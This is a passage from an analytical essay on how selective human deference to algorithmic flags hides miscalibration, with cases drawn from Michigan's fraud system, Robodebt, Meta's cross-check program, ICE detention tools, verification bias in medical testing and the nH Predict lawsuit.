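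These rates cover only people the agency accused. It did not review a comparable sample of people it had cleared, so the rates don't measure how much fraud it missed. They also exclude people who appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to a 2016 state audit, judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. People with a strong defense were probably more likely to appeal, so the percentage would probably have been higher if everyone accused had appealed.

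The interim review also found that the main cause of the errors was averaging a person's wages over a quarter, which the agency had done in 72% of the reversals. CSG had recommended averaging for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible record of their earnings.

Averaging wages over a quarter can make an honest person look like a fraudster if she worked for part of the quarter and claimed benefits for the rest. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings for them. Averaging assigns her $400 in wages every week, so she appears to have hidden $3,200. It also understates her earnings in the five weeks she worked, from $1,040 to $400 a week, but this doesn't offset the first error because she claimed no benefits in those weeks, so the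 agency owes her nothing for them.

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The state agreed to refund more than $20.8 million. But in 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors whom the accused had tried to hold personally liable, because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

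### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government made the same mistake with averages on a national scale. In 2015 it began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people had reported while receiving benefits. If the figures did not match and a person could not supply payslips or bank statements, the government could divide the annual income evenly between fortnights and demand that the person repay any apparent overpayment.

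Centrelink staff used to examine discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payroll records, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Under the online system introduced in 2016, people had to find the evidence on their own, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. The system could then calculate a debt without an officer examining the case, so, as in Michigan's automatic cases, nobody was in a position to accept or reject the result.

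The government used the scheme to look for people it might have overpaid, and counted the money it expected to recover as a budget saving. It made no comparable effort to find people it had underpaid. People who could prove their actual earnings could have a debt reduced or canceled, but without proof, the government kept the debt it had calculated from their average earnings.

In November 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully establish a debt from averaged income alone. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Unlike Michigan's error rate, these totals count debts that had no valid legal basis, and a correct income calculation might have shown that some of these people did owe money. A royal commission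 concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

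## Whose posts get a second look in content moderation?

Meta has protected some users' posts much as it protected ads from its Chinese agencies. Under its cross-check program, which dates from 2013, it leaves up flagged posts by selected users until a person has reviewed them. Whether flagging a post or clearing it favors the company depends partly on who posted it. A senator or large advertiser whose post is removed by mistake can complain directly to an executive, but most people can't.

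### From flag to appeal

Meta's software checks new posts on Facebook and Instagram against the company's rules, and users can report posts it misses. Classifiers, models that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, remove some posts automatically. Less certain cases go to human reviewers, who remove the post or leave it up.

Meta has several chances to prevent or reverse a wrongful removal. Extra reviewers may look at the post before it comes down, and Meta re-examines some removals afterwards. The person who posted can usually appeal, first to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions.

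A mistaken decision to leave a post up is harder to correct. The person who posted it has no reason to complain, so someone else has to see the post, report it and then contest Meta's decision to leave it up. After one such challenge, the Oversight Board ruled in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) that Meta should take down a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. But if everyone who sees a harmful post approves of it, Meta may never receive a report.

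### Who was on the cross-check lists

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published internal documents about cross-check from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. Meta then asked the Oversight Board to review the program, and the Board published its findings in December 2022 in *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*.

About 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, were on the cross-check lists in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add a user or entity to them. The lists included politicians, publishers, celebrities, human rights defenders, businesses, and accounts that Meta had often penalized by mistake.

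Some of these groups could get onto the lists much more easily than others. Meta had a team responsible for enrolling every eligible government official, and some businesses qualified by spending or generating a certain amount of money. But Meta had no comprehensive system for finding journalists and human rights defenders, and relied on staff who knew the local market to add them. The Oversight Board could not check how many Meta had missed, because the company refused to disclose who was on the lists.

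### Five reviews before a removal

When software or a reviewer flagged a post from a listed account, Meta left it up and sent it to a regional team. If that team agreed that the post broke the rules, a more specialized team reviewed it. Difficult cases could go on to lawyers, policy staff and senior executives, for up to five reviews in total. Meta took a post down only if it failed every review it received.

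This is the "believe the negative" rule from medical testing. Suppose that three reviewers each judge 90% of posts correctly and make independent errors. If all three must agree to a removal, they will remove 0.1% of the posts that follow the rules and leave up 27% of those that break them. If a majority is enough, both figures are 2.8%. In practice, the later reviewers had more context than the first, so some of their reversals may have been corrections that a majority vote would have missed.

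In 2021, Meta began introducing a second route, open to posts by any user. An algorithm ranked flagged posts by factors such as how likely the flag was to be mistaken, the expected audience and the sensitivity of the account. But reviewers had to deal with the listed accounts first.

| | Posts by listed accounts | Posts chosen by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
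| If nobody reviews the post | It stays up | Meta removes it after two to four days |
| Share of reviewed posts cleared | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

When reviewers fell behind, the delay helped listed users and hurt everyone else. Meta guaranteed a second look to listed users' posts, even in periods when most of the flags against them were correct. It removed other users' posts unread if reviewers didn't reach them in time, although reviewers were clearing at least seven in ten of the posts they did read from that queue. The unread posts probably included fewer mistaken flags, since the algorithm was supposed to put the most likely mistakes first. Even so, the Board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number of them.

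Meta took more than five days on average to reach a final decision on a listed account's post. The average was about 12 days in the United States and 17 in Afghanistan and Syria, and one decision took 222 days. Most people who see a post see it soon after it appears, so a removal five days later prevents little of the harm.

Meta said the posts it considered less severe waited longest. But when the Brazilian soccer star Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without their consent, it stayed up for more than a day, and users viewed it 56 million times across Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog. It told the Board that it would normally have disabled Neymar's account but had only removed the content.

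### Measuring success by reversals

Meta judged cross-check mainly by its "overturn rate", the share of flagged posts that reviewers cleared. Meta wanted a high rate, reasoning that if reviewers never reversed a flag, it must be checking the wrong posts.

A high overturn rate can mean either that the original flags were poor or that reviewers excused violations, since reviewers who cleared every post would overturn 100% of flags. Meta could have told the two apart by having other reviewers judge a sample of the same posts without knowing who had written them. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. It also lacked statistically significant data on whether listed accounts received lighter penalties.

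### Preventing mistakes or protecting revenue?

Meta had a serious case for some form of extra review. It made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million daily mistakes. The mistakes it wanted to prevent included removing reporting from conflict zones, photographs of breast reconstruction after a mastectomy, and posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Meta also said cross-check reviewers applied the same rules to listed accounts as to everyone else.

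The Board agreed that such a system could be useful, but concluded that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns. It also called the claim of equal rules misleading, because only a small share of posts reached reviewers who could apply every exception, such as the one for newsworthy content. Meta could not remove posts from listed accounts until those reviewers had seen them.

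The evidence of a business motive is strong because much of it comes from Meta. In its description of cross-check, Meta says it lists high-value advertisers "to protect revenue". It told the Board that it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of violating posts, because of "the perception of censorship". It also gave its highest sensitivity rating to cases where a mistake might reach the chief executive.

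The motive is less clear in two other parts of the Board's evidence. Accounts in the United States and Canada produced 42% of the posts reviewed under the list system, although those countries had 9% of Facebook's monthly users. The Board connected this to Meta's much higher revenue per user there. But Meta may also have known more about prominent people in its home market, or accounts there may have had larger international audiences. Meta also later signed a streaming deal with Neymar, but nothing in the Board's opinion shows that the prospect of a deal affected his penalty.

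### Changes to cross-check since 2022

Meta agreed to implement 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations fully and 15 in part. It rejected five and promised to assess the feasibility of one. Its commitments included eliminating the backlog, separating business accounts from human rights cases where possible, and continuing to remove the most severe content while it awaited review.

Meta refused to label listed accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets for abuse and false reports. It also refused to publish how many views posts received during extra review before it removed them. The second refusal is harder to defend, because a total would not identify anyone, and Meta had already researched how cross-check exposed users to violating posts.

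The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had cleared the backlog for listed accounts and cut its list of enforcement exemptions, which discard flags without review, by more than half. In 2022, Meta was applying about a thousand automatic exemptions a day, mostly from its rules on spam and impersonation.

In March 2025, Meta's cross-check teams asked the Oversight Board how to extend the program to more users. Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes that Meta then invested further in another system, Dynamic Multi Review, which sends posts back to reviewers until a majority agrees. Meta decides how many reviews a post needs partly by its audience and potential for harm. This is a better model than the lists because it doesn't depend on who posted, and a majority can correct mistakes in either direction. But it supplements the lists rather than replacing them.

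By the end of 2025, Meta considered its work on regular audits of the lists complete. It was still assessing whether it could separate business accounts from human rights cases, a recommendation it had earlier agreed to implement in part. It had not published cross-check's error rates or delays, and planned to validate the figures before deciding how to share them.

### Fewer removals since January 2025

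Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 7, 2025 announcement of a broader change. Meta would keep scanning for illegal content and severe violations, but wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations. It would also require "much higher confidence" from its filters before removing a post.

Raising the threshold for everyone is a more open way to reduce wrongful removals than exempting chosen accounts, and Meta had good reason to try it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that 10% to 20% of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of posts a day, so that rate would mean at least 200,000 mistakes daily.

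Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, the reduction later exceeded 75%. But a company can make fewer wrongful removals by removing fewer posts. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules, and Meta removes 900 of them along with 100 harmless posts. If it then removes only 450 violating posts and 50 harmless ones, it has halved its wrongful removals, but the violating posts left up have risen from 100 to 550.

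Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Actions against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million over the same period. Meta had also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, so some of the posts it stopped removing were no longer violations.

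Accuracy seems to have improved as well. Meta turned off some error-prone systems, improved others and began requiring several reviews for some removals. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By mid-2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These are higher than the 80% to 90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, though the two measures may not cover exactly the same removals.

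Meta presented the new approach as a defense of free expression. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the company had relaxed its rules selectively, particularly to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. That criticism addresses which speech benefited but doesn't establish why Meta made the change. Meta could also have wanted to cut costs or please the incoming Trump administration, but the timing alone is weaker evidence of its motive than the internal documents about its advertising business.

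### Measuring wrongful removals and missed violations

To measure wrongful removals, Meta has people check a sample of removed posts and uses their answers to estimate its precision, the share of removals that were correct. To measure missed violations, it estimates prevalence, the percentage of all views on Facebook or Instagram that go to violating content.

Meta's *Precision* explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to settle any disagreement. That is a sensible safeguard, but precision doesn't reflect how many posts Meta removes. In the example above, it is 90% both before and after Meta halves its removals.

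Prevalence should rise in that situation if Meta keeps measuring it the same way. The table shows Meta's estimates for violent and graphic content on Facebook from its successive reports, including *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and its work to reduce mistaken removals |
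| Q3 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Changes to reviewer training and labeling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

By Meta's estimates, people on Facebook were therefore about three times as likely to see such content in mid-2026 as in late 2024. Some of the increase may reflect only the new labeling, and wars or attacks can produce more violent footage whatever the company's policy. Meta could have separated these causes by having reviewers label one sample under both the old and new procedures. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from weaker enforcement. Meta also announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which could make comparisons with earlier years even harder.

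Although some categories got worse, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. Meta attributes the drop to large language models finding posts that its older systems had missed.

Even a perfect estimate of prevalence could not reveal selective deference, because prevalence combines violations that Meta never detected with those it flagged and then left up. To separate the two, Meta would need to publish what happened to its flags, including how many it discarded and for which kinds of account. It does publish some records of corrected errors. For hateful conduct, for example, the "Correcting mistakes" section of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers only mistaken removals, counting the appeals against removals and the posts Meta restored.

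Meta therefore measures both kinds of error, but one less carefully than the other. It directly estimates how often its removals are wrong, but has published no estimate of how often it wrongly discards flags.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more information about moderation errors by requiring large platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, broken down by language. But the Act doesn't define an error for these indicators. A platform can count the automated removals it reverses after complaints, but it has no similar record of posts its software wrongly cleared unless someone reports them or the platform samples cleared posts.

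The Act's public database has a similar gap. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must explain its reasons to the person who posted it and send a copy to the database. If it rejects a report and leaves the post up, it must inform the person who reported it, but it doesn't have to add the decision to the database.

The Act's complaint procedures are more balanced. Both the person who posted and the person who reported can challenge a decision within the platform, then take it to a certified independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which accepts disputes about Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The rulings are not binding, but platforms must publish the number and outcomes of these disputes and how often they complied. The figures can include both wrongful removals and posts wrongly left up, but only when someone knew about the decision and contested it. The share of successful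 appeals is therefore not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

The Act also forbids platforms from deciding internal complaints solely by automated means. That rule matters more as Meta hands moderation to language models. *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the company plans to give them more of its human review work by the end of the year. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people whose Facebook or Instagram accounts are wrongly banned can often appeal only to more AI. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first, an appeal will correct few of them.

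## How does selective deference hide miscalibration from audits?

Meta can check a removal by having someone reread the post, but ICE has no similar way to check a detention. If officers detain someone who would have attended every hearing and committed no crime, that person gets no chance to prove it, and the decision looks the same in ICE's records as a correct one. A mistaken release is easier to spot, because the person misses a hearing or the police arrest them.

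To check whether a model is calibrated, an auditor has to compare its stated probabilities with what people went on to do. Selective deference removes many of the cases the auditor needs for this comparison.

### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call the recorded outcome of a case its label. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if a judge releases him, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

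Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied the same problem in pretrial release. It is hard to solve because judges may act on facts missing from the data. Suppose two defendants have identical scores, and the judge releases only the one whose employer vouched for him in court. The released defendant's good behavior is weak evidence of how the other would have behaved. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

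The missing outcomes also limit which changes in policy an auditor can assess. An auditor can use the records of released defendants to estimate roughly how many arrests a stricter judge would have prevented, but not how many more would have occurred under a more lenient judge, because nobody observed the detained defendants at liberty. A harsh office's records therefore include arrests that support detaining more people, but they can't show that any particular detention was unnecessary.

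Selective deference makes miscalibration harder to detect. Officers can test a recommendation to release someone only by following it, because detaining the person prevents them from seeing what would have happened after release. For the same reason, following a recommendation to detain never tests it. Officers who accept recommendations to detain and override recommendations to release therefore lose most of the outcomes that could have shown whether the tool was right.

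A bank instead lacks outcomes for the flags it discards, because it learns whether a payment was suspicious only by investigating. U.S. Bank got some of those outcomes from below-threshold tests until it stopped running the tests.

### What an auditor can conclude from 1,000 cases

Suppose a tool estimates a 30% risk of arrest for each of 1,000 people and advises releasing all of them. The tool is badly calibrated, because only 15% would be arrested if everyone were released. Officers override the advice and detain 600 people. Of the 400 they release, 48 are arrested.

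The auditor knows about those 48 arrests but not what the other 600 people would have done. At one extreme, none of them would have been arrested, and the true rate is 48 out of 1,000. At the other, all of them would have been, and it is 648 out of 1,000. For N people, of whom officers detain D, and A arrests among those released, the limits are:

lowest possible rate = A / N

highest possible rate = (A + D) / N

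The distance between the limits is D / N, the share of people detained. The table compares this office with one that detains only 100 of the same 1,000 people.

| | 600 detained | 100 detained |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 400 | 900 |
| Arrests among them | 48 (12%) | 130 (14.4%) |
| Lowest possible rate for all 1,000 | 4.8% | 13% |
| Highest possible rate for all 1,000 | 64.8% | 23% |
| Could the tool's 30% be right? | Yes | No |

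In the second office, the auditor can reject the 30% figure without knowing how officers chose whom to detain. Random variation in a group this size is too small to explain the gap between 23% and 30%. In the first office, the same tool passes the audit, and it would also pass if it had stated a risk of 5% or 60%.

Auditors become unable to detect the error well before officers detain a majority of the group. If about 14% of released people are arrested, an auditor can rule out a true rate of 30% only while officers detain less than about 18% of the group.

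The 12% arrest rate among released people does not prove that the tool's stated 30% is wrong, because the agency could reply that its officers detained the most dangerous people. For the tool to be right, 252 of the 600 detained people, or 42%, would have to have been arrested if released. That is three and a half times the rate among those who were released. The federal probation research gives little reason to expect officers to pick out risky people that well, but this office's own records cannot rule it out.

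An auditor can narrow the range by making assumptions. If the officers did no worse than chance, the detained people were at least as risky as the released ones, and the lower limit rises from 4.8% to 12%. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't help, because only a lower upper limit would expose the error. Assuming that detained people were at most twice as risky as released ones would bring the upper limit down to 19.2%, which is low enough. If they could have been four times as risky, the upper limit is 33.6%, and the tool passes again. The auditor can't use the arrest records to choose between two and four.

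*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also reports ranges rather than single figures when a decision-maker, such as a judge, sees more than the recorded data. A single estimate requires the further assumptions that people with the same recorded facts have the same risk whether or not officers released them, and that people of every recorded type have some chance of release.

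Selective deference can undermine an audit because officers may base overrides on facts they never record, and an office that favors detention may release almost nobody. In 2018, ICE's New York office released five of 163 low-risk people. Even if ICE had tracked those five, the absconding rate for all 163 could have been almost anything.

### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure a screening test's accuracy. They need to know who really has the disease, which may require a biopsy, but doctors mostly perform biopsies on patients with abnormal results. Begg and Greenes (1983) studied the resulting error, called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes as closely related to selective labels.

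Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease | Estimated disease among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the 115 patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a true positive rate of 91%. It correctly cleared only 35 of 60 healthy patients, or 58%. Both figures are misleading because the biopsied group contains three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans but only a tenth of those with normal ones.

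*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that Begg and Greenes' correction applies the proportions found among verified patients to the unverified ones. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 cases among all 400. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, and correctly cleared 350 of 383 healthy patients, or 91%, whereas the uncorrected figures made it look better at catching cancer than at clearing healthy patients.

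The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy, an assumption statisticians call missing at random. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, probably fewer than one in eight of the other 360 had cancer, which would make the corrected true positive rate of 57% too low. Hunink and colleagues extended the method to cases where other recorded factors influenced the choice, but it cannot account for unrecorded ones.

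Making the same assumption in the detention example means ignoring the officers' judgment. All 1,000 people have the same score, so the correction applies the 12% arrest rate among released people to everyone. That estimate is much closer to the true 15% than the tool's 30% is. It is close only because the officers in the example were poor at identifying risky people, which is what the agency and its critics would disagree about.

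A separate problem is that when few cases are verified, a handful of results can greatly change the corrected rate. If the biopsies in Cronin and Vickers' example had found cancer in one rather than five of the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected true positive rate would have been 87% rather than 57%. A published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected rate of 100% because it found no missed cases among the patients it verified. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have reduced this to 70%.

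They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which the true AUC was 0.75 and doctors verified 10% of cases. The corrected estimates were right on average, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. Such a study is about as precise as a fully verified study of 100 patients. A large caseload can therefore give an auditor false confidence if staff allowed only a few outcomes to occur.

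### Agreement between staff and the model

An agency that lacks outcome data may instead report how often its staff agree with the model. ICE raised that figure by changing its tool's recommendations to more closely match what officers were already doing. If the tool in the 1,000-person example recommended detaining everyone, the same decisions would count as 60% agreement instead of 40%, but the stated risk would still be twice the true risk.

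Agreement can also be high because both sides miss the same errors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses hospitals' use of an automated judge, a second AI system that accepts or rejects the first one's outputs. It warns against relying on agreement with the judge to detect harm, because the judge's scoring criteria may not cover that harm. If neither system checks for a dangerous drug interaction, for example, they will agree on the prescription.

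That paper recommends that clinicians review samples of both the outputs the judge rejects and those it accepts. By contrast, the 2024 audit of ICE's overrides examined only releases.

### Precision on flagged cases

Precision is calculated from the flagged cases that investigators check, which may not be representative. Suppose a model flags 1,000 payments at a bank, and 300 of them are fraudulent. Investigators have time to check only 200, so they choose the most suspicious and find fraud in 120. The bank reports a precision of 60%, but the precision across all 1,000 flagged payments is 30%.

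*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of positives that turn out to be correct is unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive check. If other information about the patient also influences that choice, the figure can be wrong. An investigator who reads a file before deciding whether to pursue a flag is using other information, so the share of pursued flags that prove correct can be wrong for the same reason.

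Even if the bank investigated all 1,000 flags, precision wouldn't measure the model's accuracy on the 9,000 payments it cleared. The model might have given each of those payments a 1% chance of being fraudulent when 10% of them were, and the bank couldn't tell because it would have no outcomes for them.

In detention, the flags are the hardest outputs to check because an auditor could observe later behavior only among the flagged people ICE released. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 3% of flagged people, and its own staff chose which ones.

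### Reversals on appeal and nH Predict

Appeals are decided by someone outside the original process, so a high reversal rate can look like proof that a model is usually wrong. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, relies partly on that argument. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from the company's subsidiary naviHealth. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool predicts how much nursing or rehabilitation care patients will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients.

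The plaintiffs, who are patients and the estates of patients who died, first sued in November 2023. The patients were covered by Medicare Advantage, a privately run alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to cut off coverage too early, despite knowing the tool had a "90% error rate". In this setting, a flag is an output that supports denying care, and it saves the insurer money.

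The plaintiffs allege that reviewers reverse more than 90% of denials, either in the insurer's internal appeals or before federal administrative law judges. They make this claim "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it. They also say that more than 80% of denied requests for advance approval succeed on appeal, citing a senator's statement at a 2023 hearing.

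They say that patients appeal about 0.2% of denials. That figure comes from an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organization, of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Those plans are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage, so the true rate for UnitedHealth's patients could be much higher or lower.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about errors and reversals. The company says the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market rather than its own plans. A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth business, said the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not decide coverage, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

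Even if both of the plaintiffs' figures were correct for UnitedHealth, they would not establish a 90% error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, and nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. If every appeal decision were correct, the share of wrongful denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The reversal rate can greatly overestimate the share of denials that are wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 denials are wrong, and 18 of the 20 appeals come from wrongly denied patients. Reviewers would reverse 90% of the appealed denials, although only 10% of all denials were wrong. This could happen if patients with strong cases were more likely to appeal, or if their doctors encouraged them to.

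The reversal rate can also be lower than the true error rate. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 denials are wrong, but they fall on the frailest patients, and only five of those patients manage to appeal, along with 15 whose denials were correct. The reversal rate would be 25%, half the true error rate. The plaintiffs themselves argue that illness and lack of money keep many people from appealing. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, died while his appeals were pending.

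A reversal also doesn't always mean that someone judged the denial to be wrong. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches an administrative law judge. If so, the reversal rate at that stage partly measures how often the insurer chooses not to contest the appeal. UnitedHealth denies this allegation too.

A patient can also win one appeal and soon lose the next. Glennette Kell, who had injured her leg, successfully appealed when UnitedHealth ended her nursing coverage in September 2023. UnitedHealth denied coverage again, and in October the same outside reviewer upheld the new denial. Both decisions could have been correct if her condition had changed, but according to the complaint she still couldn't walk. Other plaintiffs, including Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, lost their formal appeals. Their losses don't disprove the 90% figure, because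 people who lose appeals have more reason to sue.

A wrongful denial also doesn't necessarily mean that nH Predict made an error. Staff might have denied coverage for a reason unrelated to its prediction, or the prediction might have been accurate for an average patient but wrong for this one. Patients don't appeal when an insurer covers more care than they need, so appeals cannot reveal cases where nH Predict overestimated the care a patient needed.

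### The nH Predict case in 2026

The court has not decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions or how accurate it is. The judge dismissed most of the original claims but let two contract claims continue. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that the tool replaced those people, without proving that its predictions were wrong.

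In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how the tool works, how the company oversees it, and the incentives of staff who recommend care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company does not have to hand over the tool's source code, rules or underlying data. Without them, an independent test of the tool's calibration would be much harder.

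The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase suggests a change in policy or practice, but it does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

As of September 2026, the court had not certified a class, so the case still formally represented only the named plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until December 31, 2026 to request certification. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

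### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A hospital may know what happened to every patient and still misjudge its model, because treatment can prevent what the model predicted, just as closer supervision can prevent arrests. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, and doctors treat them all and prevent half of the expected cases, the model appears to overstate risk by a factor of two, as the tool in the detention example actually did.

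Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that a model can appear less accurate as it helps doctors prevent more harm. They simulated a model whose true performance stayed constant while the share of patients receiving treatment rose. After a rise of 16 percentage points, the observed true positive rate was off by about 40% of its true value, and precision by about 65%. A hospital that relied on those figures might retrain or abandon a model that was working.

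The reliability of the model's clears was not affected in this way, because Ansari and colleagues assume that the model influences treatment only through its alerts. They correct the other measures by estimating how many bad outcomes would have occurred without the model. This requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which depends on knowing every important reason why some patients were treated and others were not. Nobody can confirm from the data that no important reason is missing.

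Looking only at untreated patients creates a different error. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals rarely choose whom to treat at random, so the untreated patients are unrepresentative. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble those usually treated. They can't do this if a hospital treats everyone above a fixed score, because there are no untreated patients above that score.

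Chen and colleagues also show that averaging a model's AUC across treated and untreated patients can lead a hospital to choose the worse of two models. Giving high scores to the patients whom treatment helps most lowers a model's average, because those patients, once treated, avoid the predicted outcome. Evaluating models on the control group of a randomized trial avoids both problems, because chance alone determines who goes untreated.

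The errors are harder to catch because outcomes arrive late. *Validation is not enough* reports that hospitals may wait hours to months for the outcomes they need to check a deployed model. By then, staff may have acted on the model's advice many times and changed those outcomes.

Acting on a model's predictions can also make a bad model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep its measured performance after deployment even though using it harms patients. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that a group of patients will not benefit from a treatment and doctors stop offering it to them, the patients' poor outcomes will seem to confirm the prediction.

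Miscalibration is especially hard to detect in predictions of how long patients need care, because an insurer can end the stay it is predicting. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that the company set staff a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, which the company denies. If staff met such a target, the recorded stays would match the projections almost perfectly, even if many patients went home too soon.

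## What does selective deference do to the data used to train models?

If an insurer ends nursing home stays early and trains its next model on its own records, the model will predict that similar patients need little care, whatever they really needed.

Feedback data are the logged decisions, overrides, appeals and outcomes that an institution uses to retrain or evaluate a model. Selective deference can damage these data in two ways. Some outcomes never happen, so nobody can record them, and the institution records some human decisions as if they were correct.

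### Missing outcomes and false labels

Which problem a system has depends on its training label, the value the model learns to predict. If an agency retrains a detention tool to predict whether people will miss a hearing, the label will be missing for everyone the agency detained, which is the same gap auditors face. The remaining labels will still be correct.

If the label is instead the officer's final decision, every case has a label, so the data look complete. But the model then learns to predict what officers do rather than what the people they detained would have done if released, and every unjustified detention counts as a correct flag in the training data.

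| Training label | Cases with no label | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a hearing after release | People the agency detained | None |
| Officer's decision to detain | None | Unjustified detentions count as correct |
| Fraud found by an investigator | Alerts nobody investigated | None |
| Fraud found, with uninvestigated alerts entered as "no fraud" | None | Ignored fraud counts as legitimate |
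| Days the insurer paid for | None | Stays cut short count as the care patients needed |

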